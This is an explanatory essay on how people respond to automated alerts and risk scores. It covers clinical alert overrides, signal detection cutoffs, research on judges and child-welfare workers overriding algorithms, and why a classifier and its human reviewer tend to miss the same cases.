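Whether a flag is worth answering also depends on what else the person has to do. If all 109 flags arrive in one shift and each takes two minutes, answering them takes more than three and a half hours. A nurse with other sick patients may have to neglect them to answer every flag, so it can be reasonable to ignore a flag that would deserve an answer on a quieter day.

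Now suppose the harm from ignoring one dangerous case equals the effort of ten responses. Answering all 109 flags takes 109 units of effort, while ignoring them causes 90 units of harm, so ignoring them is better on average. But then nobody acts on any of the nine dangerous cases the classifier found, and the people harmed may not be the people who saved the effort. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) assumes in its calculations that the operator and the whole system have the same costs and benefits. In a hospital, staff make most of the effort to answer an alarm, but patients bear most of the harm if it is ignored.

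A blanket policy also wastes information. Suppose 10 of the 109 flags have some visible feature, such as a second abnormal reading, and 5 of those 10 are correct. Answering all 10 uses 10 units and saves 50. Only 4 of the other 99 are correct, so ignoring those still makes sense. This is the reasoning behind ranking alerts by severity, but it helps only if people look at a flag long enough to see which group it belongs to.

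People usually have to estimate *p* from experience, and an early run of false flags can mislead them. If 8.3% of flags are correct, the first 20 will all be false about 18% of the time. Someone who then stops investigating will find few of the correct flags that would have changed their mind, so their distrust can persist even after the classifier improves.

People do not follow the rule exactly. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer had students do a task that resembled running a production line. The students only partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment, which is the opposite of alarm fatigue.

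### Drug alerts, reminders and monitors

Doctors often dismiss alerts about prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to find out why. They analysed the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

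Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, if clinicians who receive three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, those who receive five would accept about 10%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so the number of reminders per visit seems to matter more than the amount of work.

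Clinicians may override repeated reminders for reasons other than fatigue. A doctor who had a good reason to reject a reminder in March probably still has that reason in June. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode 52%. There were more than a million flags, too many for Ancker and colleagues to review by hand, so they treated repeats as a sign of low value without knowing how many were useful.

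They also looked for desensitisation, a gradual loss of response to the same alert over time. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That reminder was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and in an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard (2012), doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for research did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

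*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from one year at a hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, often after staff had recorded the allergy. Fewer than 10% of the alerts involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest involved related drugs. Many of these alerts were probably false alarms, although receiving a drug does not prove that the patient tolerated it.

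The override rate barely varied with the patient's history with the drug or the severity of the possible reaction. It was 98.9% for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for those with no record of it. It was 98.5% for potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for milder ones. If prescribers had weighed each alert, we would expect larger differences. Doctors at the hospital also told the researchers informally that they often anticipated false alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them. This is good evidence that prescribers overrode alerts out of habit, but it doesn't show how many of the overrides were mistakes.

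Hospitals are also adding sources of alarms. Nurses on general wards usually measure vital signs every four to six hours, whereas wearable sensors measure them continuously. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies and found that these devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier. The effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed, and alarm overload was among the difficulties. An earlier warning helps only if someone acts on it, so ignored alarms could partly explain the mixed results, as could differences in wards and patients.

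### How many overrides are mistakes

Someone has to examine the case to find out whether an override was a mistake. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022), Park, Chae and colleagues had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review the records behind 382 drug alerts in a Seoul emergency department and judge both the alert and the doctor's response.

| | Doctor overrode it | Doctor accepted it | Reviewers could not judge the response | Total |
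|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 15 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 | 354 |

Only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant, close to the 8% in the example of 10,000 cases. The doctors overrode 355 alerts, and 340 of those overrides (96%) were justified, which looks like excellent judgement. But the other 15 overrides dismissed relevant alerts. There were only 28 relevant alerts in total, so more than half of the useful warnings had no effect.

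The reviewers approved of 92.4% of the doctors' responses. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right 92.7% of the time but would have acted on none of the 28 relevant alerts.

The figure of 15 is uncertain, because the reviewers agreed only weakly on whether a response was appropriate. Park and colleagues also chose their sample from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so the percentages do not apply to all alerts in the hospital.

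In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The share depends heavily on the type of alert. In one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers judged 92% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts appropriate, but only 12% of overrides of drug-interaction alerts. The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. The researchers reviewed 300 overrides and deliberately took 200 of them from prescribers who overrode often, which may have lowered the figure.

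Five of the studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined the consequences of inappropriate overrides, and all five linked them to more harm from drugs. Masud and colleagues cite an estimate that inappropriate overrides multiply the risk of such harm by six.

The override rate depends on how researchers count overrides. In the software's log, doctors overrode 200 of the 382 alerts in Seoul and changed the prescription after the other 182. But the reviewers found that many doctors who dropped a prescription after an alert ordered the same drug for the same patient within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides raised the rate from 52% to 93%.

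An alert can also be useful even when a doctor overrides it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a randomised trial of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode the alert 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alert received an order in line with its advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors did not. Blood pressure also fell further in the patients whose doctors saw it. The alert appeared when a doctor opened the patient's file, before the two had talked, and many doctors apparently dismissed it and then followed its advice later in the visit.

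A high override rate means that most flags don't change decisions when they appear. If the rate is equally high for mild and deadly dangers, people may not be reading the flags. But the rate doesn't measure how many correct flags people dismissed or whether they acted on the advice later. To find out, reviewers have to judge a sample of overridden and accepted flags.

### One person, two cutoffs

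Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, explains how the same person can dismiss flags too readily and trust the absence of a flag too much. It treats a person much like a classifier, weighing uncertain evidence and acting if it is stronger than some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite.

One can express the cutoff as a ratio, β: how many times more likely the evidence must be in a dangerous case than in a harmless one before the person acts. The best value is

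β = (odds against danger) × (cost of acting needlessly / net loss from a miss).

A flag raises the odds that a case is dangerous and silence lowers them, so Meyer and Kuchar give the person a low cutoff after a flag and a high one after silence. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless action, and the person's own evidence is independent of the classifier's, given whether the case is dangerous. The 10,000 cases then give these values.

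| What the person sees | Odds against danger | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 999 to 1 | 10 |
| A flag | 11 to 1 | 0.11 |
| Silence | 9,890 to 1 | 99 |

The person should act on a flag unless their own evidence favours "harmless" by more than about nine to one. Without a flag, they should act only if that evidence favours "dangerous" by about 99 to one.

Suppose the person has hardly ever seen a real danger and believes that one case in 10,000 is dangerous, when the true rate is one in 1,000. Both cutoffs become ten times too high. The person dismisses flags they should have answered, and also ignores strong evidence of danger when the classifier raises no flag. Underestimating the harm from a miss has the same effect. A single mistaken belief can therefore lead someone both to dismiss correct flags and to trust the absence of a flag too much, without any contradiction in their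 attitude to the classifier.

This makes trust hard to sum up in one number. Meyer and Kuchar measure it by the gap between the two cutoffs on a logarithmic scale. Too small a gap means too little trust in the classifier, and too large a gap means too much. The gap can be exactly right even when both cutoffs are ten times too high. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) describes how to measure compliance and reliance separately, using the cutoff after a flag for compliance and the cutoff after silence for reliance.

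Laboratory results suggest that people often adjust their cutoffs too little in response to automated advice. Douer and Meyer asked 60 students to judge from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, with a red or green light as advice. When the students' own judgement was poor and the light was accurate, their cutoffs for the red and green lights were only about half as far apart as they should have been. But 40% of the products were defective, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when danger is rare.

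Moving the classifier's threshold affects both kinds of trust. In the table below, the middle row is the original example, the low threshold is the one considered earlier, and the high threshold flags 0.1% of harmless cases.

| Classifier's threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Dangerous cases not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | about 300 | 3% | 0 |
| Middle | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 1 |
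| High | 7 | about 10 | 41% | 3 |

Suppose preventing one harm justifies up to 20 responses, and staff have no evidence beyond the flags. Under the response rule, they should answer flags that are more than 5% likely to be correct. At the middle threshold, they answer every flag and catch nine of the ten dangerous cases. If managers lower the threshold so that the classifier also flags the tenth, each flag is only 3% likely to be correct, and staff who follow the rule ignore them all, including the ten that are correct.

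At the high threshold, staff have good reason to respond to every flag, but the classifier misses three dangerous cases. Those three are among about 9,980 unflagged cases, so staff have little reason to search for them.

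## When human overrides improve the decision

The staff in that example had no evidence beyond the flags, so they could only follow them or ignore them. A person with other evidence can do better. If a monitor reports a cardiac arrest but the nurse can see the patient sitting up and talking, a loose electrode is the more likely explanation. The main reason to let people override a classifier is that they may have information like this, which the classifier never receives.

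### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of a justified override in 1954. A formula uses facts such as age and occupation to predict that a certain professor has an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then the researcher learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to keep relying on the formula's prediction. Broken legs are too rare to have been included in the formula, but there are many kinds of rare fact, and together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

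Meehl nevertheless thought that people see broken-leg exceptions too often. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) compared formulas with the judgement of doctors, psychologists, parole boards and others across 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in another 64, and the people were more accurate in 8. In most of the studies, the people had more information than the formula.

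Grove and Meehl concluded that overrides tend to be wrong. Where a person and a formula agree, they are equally accurate, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. If people were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies seldom found that.

For decisions with two options, suppose a person overrides a share *q* of the outputs and a share *r* of those overrides are right. Accuracy then changes by

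*qr* − *q*(1 − *r*) = *q*(2*r* − 1),

so overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose a formula is right in 80 of 100 cases and a person overrides ten. If six of the overrides are right, accuracy rises to 82%. If four are right, it falls to 78%, even though someone who picked the ten cases at random could expect only two right overrides. A person can therefore have a real ability to spot errors and still make the decisions worse, as participants did in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

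Grove and Meehl's conclusion that people are usually wrong when they disagree with the formula is slightly too strong. Equal accuracy in 64 studies implies that people were right in about half of the disagreements there. A disagreement is also not always a deliberate override. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many disagreements may come from people weighing the same facts inconsistently, and that these could hide a smaller number of good overrides based on real "broken legs" (decisive facts that the formula leaves out). They knew of no study that had separated the two. If research showed that such overrides help, they would advise people to trust the formula in general and set a high threshold for overriding it.

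The more confident the formula's prediction, the stronger the evidence needed to override it. An 84% chance that the professor will go to the cinema is odds of 5.25 to 1, so a new fact makes staying at home more likely only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay in as among people who go out. A hip cast easily meets that threshold. If the professor merely looks tired, and tiredness is twice as common among people who stay in, the chance of a cinema trip falls only to 72%. Anyone can also confirm that the cast is there, and everyone knows what it does. Grove and Meehl think most supposed broken legs lack these two advantages, and a parole board's impression that a prisoner has changed lacks both.

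### Algorithm aversion

Some overrides have little to do with the case at hand. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can be wrong. Unlike alarm fatigue, it can develop without a long run of needless flags. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes experiments in which people preferred human forecasts despite clear evidence that an algorithm's were more accurate. In other experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the algorithm's output.

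Researchers have mostly observed algorithm aversion in forecasting, such as predicting students' performance on a business course, and have more often observed automation bias in diagnosis, such as finding a fault in a cockpit. One possible reason is that even excellent forecasts of human behaviour are often wrong, so people who use forecasting tools see them fail more often. But a tool's past errors, unlike evidence about a particular case such as a broken leg, give little guidance about which of its current outputs are wrong. Someone who overrides a tool because of its past errors will reject many correct outputs along with the incorrect ones.

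### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that uses administrative records to estimate the risk to the children and shows the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the model that predicts removal from the home scores any child 18 or higher, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

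A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool sometimes showed workers the wrong score. This created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and decided. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls for which the tool had shown a score.

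The workers used the tool. They sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose recalculated score met the threshold for mandatory investigation. They also departed from the tool's score more often when it was wrong.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls that the tool marked for mandatory investigation | 66% |
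| Calls that it marked although the recalculated score was too low for this | 57% |
| Calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 and a higher recalculated score | almost 60% |
| Other calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

The workers' decisions followed the recalculated score, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed one. If they had simply deferred to the tool, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever the correct score was. They were best at catching scores that were too low. When the recalculated score called for mandatory investigation, a displayed score more than 12 points too low barely changed how likely they were to send the call on. They noticed scores that were too high mainly at the top of the scale.

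De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers heard the calls and could look up the families' records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, an advantage that later recruits might not have. Because they handled every call, they could catch dangerous cases that the tool had underrated.

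The investigation outcomes also suggest that the workers were responding to real risk. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with a higher recalculated score, compared with 15% of the others.

The study doesn't rule out that workers sometimes deferred to the tool. They still sent on 57% of the calls that it had wrongly marked, and nobody knows how many of those they would have sent on without it. Some scores also changed on recalculation because records were updated as a case developed. If an investigation added information that raised a family's recalculated score, the call would look like an underestimate that a worker had caught. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes mattered less than the zeros, but the changes could make the workers look better than they were.

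### Bail judges who did better than the algorithm

The Allegheny workers were correcting a faulty tool, and a tool that works as designed is harder to improve on. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm there scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

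Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because judges who release more people usually release riskier ones, and comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to them. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate that would have resulted from releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would match the benchmark exactly, so only a judge who ranked them differently could do better or worse.

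Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges received similar defendants. The people released by lenient judges therefore gave some indication of how those detained by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers extrapolated from these differences to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had decided. Several extrapolation methods gave similar results.

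On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and the rest did worse. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to choose their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, for defendants who looked similar on paper, and had similar years of experience. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

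The weaker judges also treated facts with little predictive value as reasons to override the algorithm. They gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, although that case was almost no evidence of how those defendants would behave.

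These judges had little chance to learn anything useful for themselves. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and they seldom asked the defendant a question. People who can investigate a case properly may do better than the 90% figure suggests.

### Is a person with a machine better than either alone?

Experiments in other fields have had similar results to the bail study. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI system's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

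The effect of combining people with an AI system depended largely on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI system was better alone. One group of researchers used the same design and display for several tasks, including tasks of both kinds.

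| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the machine is wrong. This would create a safety problem as classifiers improve, because the better a classifier is compared with its reviewer, the more likely the reviewer's overrides are to do harm on average.

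More recent evidence shows the same pattern for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments and extract results from 420 papers, nearly all of them outside the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). Gains were larger where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI system were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, although they had made no significant difference in the earlier review.

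The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI system alone. The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. They also excluded experiments with simple classifiers, so the 2024 review is still more relevant to many of the alarms and risk scores that people oversee.

Neither review shows whether a person is useful as a safety layer, because overall performance can hide a change in the mix of errors. Suppose a classifier makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, 10 of them missed dangerous cases and 20 false alarms. A reviewer catches five of the missed cases but adds 15 false alarms. The total rises to 40 errors, so the classifier and reviewer together are less accurate than the classifier alone, but they miss half as many dangerous cases.

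An experiment with professional radiologists helps explain why combining human and AI judgments helps less than expected. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists performed better when they had contextual information the AI system lacked, but that seeing the system's predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

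The second mistake makes people too confident when they agree with the machine. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on a scan multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to 80%. If the AI system flags the scan because of the same shadow, the probability is still 80%. A radiologist who has seen the shadow and counts the flag as separate evidence of equal strength would multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 94%.

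### Teachers and a visibly wrong grade

People sometimes fail to override even when they have all the information they need. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list beside it marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI system.

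A teacher who left the grade at 5 would be three points from the fair grade. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from AI, a difference of 0.2 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the average error was about 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance.

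The teachers therefore deferred more to AI only when it was harsh, which neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion predicts in its simple form. But the label mattered less than both groups' failure to correct a large part of an obvious error. The experiment had no group that graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so it can't show how much of this failure came from the proposal and how much from the teachers' own grading habits.

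The researchers attribute much of the AI label's effect to teachers seeing a harsh AI grader as competent. This explanation is uncertain, because teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague in both situations, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own grade. Each teacher graded only one exercise, in a survey that affected no real student. Errors would be harder to find in real grading, where nobody provides a list of correct answers.

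### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

In a famous override on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a Soviet satellite system built to detect American missile launches. The system reported one missile and then four more. Petrov judged that the warning was false and reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

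Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew that Oko was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which could detect missiles once they rose above the horizon, showed nothing.

These reasons are not equally good. Distrust of a new system applies to all its warnings, true and false, so by itself it is close to algorithm aversion. The small number of missiles was evidence about this particular warning, but it depended on an assumption about American plans, and the same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack with five missiles. The radar was the best evidence because it worked on a different principle from the satellites, and sunlight on clouds could not affect it. The absence of missiles on radar was weak evidence at first, since missiles would have taken several minutes to come into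 view, but it became stronger as time passed.

Petrov later said he had been unsure whether the attack was real, but waiting was a sensible choice even so. If it was real, radar would soon have confirmed it, though his superiors would have had some minutes less warning. If it was not, passing on the alarm could have contributed to a nuclear war. It is uncertain how close the world came to one, because Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

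One success is very weak evidence of how reliable such overrides are. Someone deciding by coin toss would have had an even chance of making the same decision. An officer who dismissed every warning of a nuclear attack would have been right every time so far, because no such attack has happened, but would be useless as a safeguard against a real one. Judging whether officers like Petrov can tell true warnings from false ones requires knowing how they respond to both.

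### What a good override needs

To improve on a classifier's decision, a person needs information that the classifier lacks or that a fault has kept from it. Without it, the person can only weigh the same facts again, usually less consistently than a formula would. The Allegheny workers had the caller's account and the original records, and Petrov had the radar. But access to evidence isn't enough. The teachers had the list of correct answers in front of them, and the doctors in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues heard every recording but still adopted errors from a failing aid.

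The person must also be able to tell a real broken leg from a vivid but irrelevant detail. The bail study suggests that seniority and override rate are both poor guides to this skill, so an organisation has to check whether each person's past overrides were right. It may then find that some people should have wide discretion and others very little.

Separate information is of little use without time to look at it. A worker who can search a family's records for ten minutes may find what the tool missed, while a judge with a written report and a five-minute hearing probably won't. New evidence may also arrive while the person waits, as it did for Petrov.

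Reviewers need more than a formal right to disagree to have real authority. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the consequences a judge expects from a decision. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who went against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame than one who followed it.

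Public scrutiny doesn't solve this problem. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed. People who can override a system also need authority over what happens afterward. At Kenwood High School, safety officials could cancel the gun alert but couldn't stop the police response that followed.

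Finally, people need feedback to learn which of their overrides were right, and in many jobs they get it for only one kind of error. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant may read about the consequences in a newspaper, but one who detains a harmless defendant never finds out. Someone who learns only from the first kind of mistake will become more cautious without becoming more accurate.

It takes about 200 overrides with known outcomes to reliably tell a person whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one whose overrides are right half the time. At the bail judges' override rate of 18%, each judge would have to decide about 1,100 cases to reach that number, and more if the outcomes for detained defendants remain unknown.

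## Why the classifier and the person fail together

A person whose overrides are usually right adds little protection if they miss the same dangerous cases as the classifier. Building or running the two layers separately is not enough to make their misses independent.

### Two kinds of independence

Multiplying the two layers' miss rates gives the chance that both miss a dangerous case only if the layers are statistically independent. This means that, for a dangerous case picked at random, a miss by one layer does not change the other's chance of missing it.

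Conditional independence given the case is a weaker property. It holds if, for each scan, the probability that the classifier and the reviewer both miss it equals the product of their individual probabilities of missing it. An organisation can hope to achieve this by keeping the layers separate, for example by hiding the classifier's output from the reviewer.

Layers can be conditionally independent and still tend to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, so independence would predict two tails in 25% of double tosses. The actual figure is

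0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26.

Neither coin affects the other. But if the first lands tails, the 60% condition is more likely to apply, so the second is more likely to land tails too. In the same way, a miss by the classifier is evidence that the case is hard.

Safety standards often rely on organisational separation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses IEEE 1012, an engineering standard that requires whoever verifies a system to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developer. Two companies could meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, with the same blind spots.

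### Eckhardt and Lee: some cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee studied how often versions of a program written by separate teams would fail on the same input. Engineers had proposed running several such versions in critical software, such as flight control, so that one team's mistake would not bring down the system.

Their model applies to any two layers that find the same cases hard. Let θ be the probability that a layer misses a given case. If the layers are conditionally independent, they both miss that case with probability θ². Averaging over all dangerous cases gives

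joint miss rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The second step follows from the definition of variance. The squared mean is the joint miss rate that independence predicts, and the variance measures how much difficulty differs between cases. Since a variance can't be negative, the actual joint miss rate is never lower than this prediction, and it equals the prediction only if all cases are equally hard.

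Suppose 90% of dangerous cases are easy and 10% are hard.

| Cases | Share of dangerous cases | Each layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 6.8% | 2.5% |

If the two layers failed independently, both would miss 0.068², or 0.46%, of cases. The real rate is more than five times as high, and almost all the joint misses are hard cases. The second layer misses 6.8% of cases overall, but 37% of those the first layer missed.

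Training both layers to do better on easy cases would barely reduce the joint miss rate. If each layer missed 0.2% of easy cases instead of 2%, its overall miss rate would fall to 5.2%, but the joint rate would still be 2.5%. Halving each layer's misses on hard cases would cut the joint rate to about 0.7%. An organisation that tracks only each layer's overall miss rate could easily spend its money on the wrong improvement.

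Eckhardt and Lee warn against treating a low failure rate as a sign of independence. In their model, two excellent layers are strongly dependent if they fail only on the same few very hard cases, and two poor layers are independent if each misses half of every kind of case.

Extra layers also help less than they would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, each program fails on one input in 5,000 on average, and the system uses the majority's output. Five programs would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen with the spread of difficulty they assumed across inputs. They chose that spread for illustration and had no data on real programs, though later experiments with human programmers also found more shared failures than would occur if programs failed independently.

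A majority vote can do harm on the hardest cases, because it helps only when most reviewers are likely to be right. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of missing a case, a majority of three will miss it about 65% of the time.

### Littlewood and Miller: different cases can be hard for each layer

A classifier and a person need not find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams develop by different methods. If the classifier misses a given case with probability *a* and the person with probability *b*, then

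joint miss rate = (mean of *a*) × (mean of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easier for the other, the covariance is negative and the two layers fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the earlier example, suppose the classifier finds one tenth of the cases hard and the person finds a different tenth hard. Each still misses 50% of its own hard cases and 2% of the rest, so each still has a miss rate of 6.8%. But the joint miss rate is now

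0.8 × (0.02 × 0.02) + 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.02) = 0.0023,

or 0.23%, half of what independence predicts and less than a tenth of the rate when the hard cases were the same.

The formula also shows why the most accurate second layer is not always the best. Suppose an organisation can back up its classifier with either a reviewer who misses 6.8% of cases and tends to miss the same ones as the classifier, or a crude test that misses 20% of cases of every kind. The reviewer reduces the joint miss rate to 2.5%, while the crude test reduces it to 1.4%, even though the test misses about three times as many cases on its own. A crude test that missed 40% of cases would lose this advantage, because the joint miss rate would be 2.7%.

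Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, consider Eckhardt and Lee's model the pessimistic extreme, because different teams and methods will rarely find exactly the same things difficult. But they see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. If that assumption were justified, multiplying the miss rates would give a safe upper limit on the joint miss rate.

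Both models describe averages over all the layers an organisation might have had, and a particular pair can do much better or worse than average. A finished classifier usually gives the same output for the same input, so *a* is either 0 or 1 for each case. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance formula still holds, because nobody knows which case will come next. But using the formula requires knowing which cases each layer misses, and nobody can work that out from theory.

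### Two engineering shortcuts

Engineers seldom know how difficulty varies from case to case, so they often summarise the dependence between layers in a single number or category.

The beta factor, which reliability engineers have used since the 1970s, is the share β of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backup. If two similar components each fail with probability *p*, then both fail with probability of about

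β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With *p* = 1% and β = 10%, the joint failure rate is about 0.11%, roughly ten times the 0.01% that independence predicts. Shared causes account for nearly all of it, so halving each component's failure rate would only halve the joint rate, whereas under independence it would cut the joint rate to a quarter.

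Engineers estimate β from past failures or from a checklist about how separate and different the components are. For hardware, they typically use values of about 1% to 10%. The example with easy and hard cases would need a β of about 34%, so using a value meant for valves or sensors could badly underestimate how often two layers of judgement fail together. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation figure could capture the dependence between programs, since the chance of a shared error probably varies with the input.

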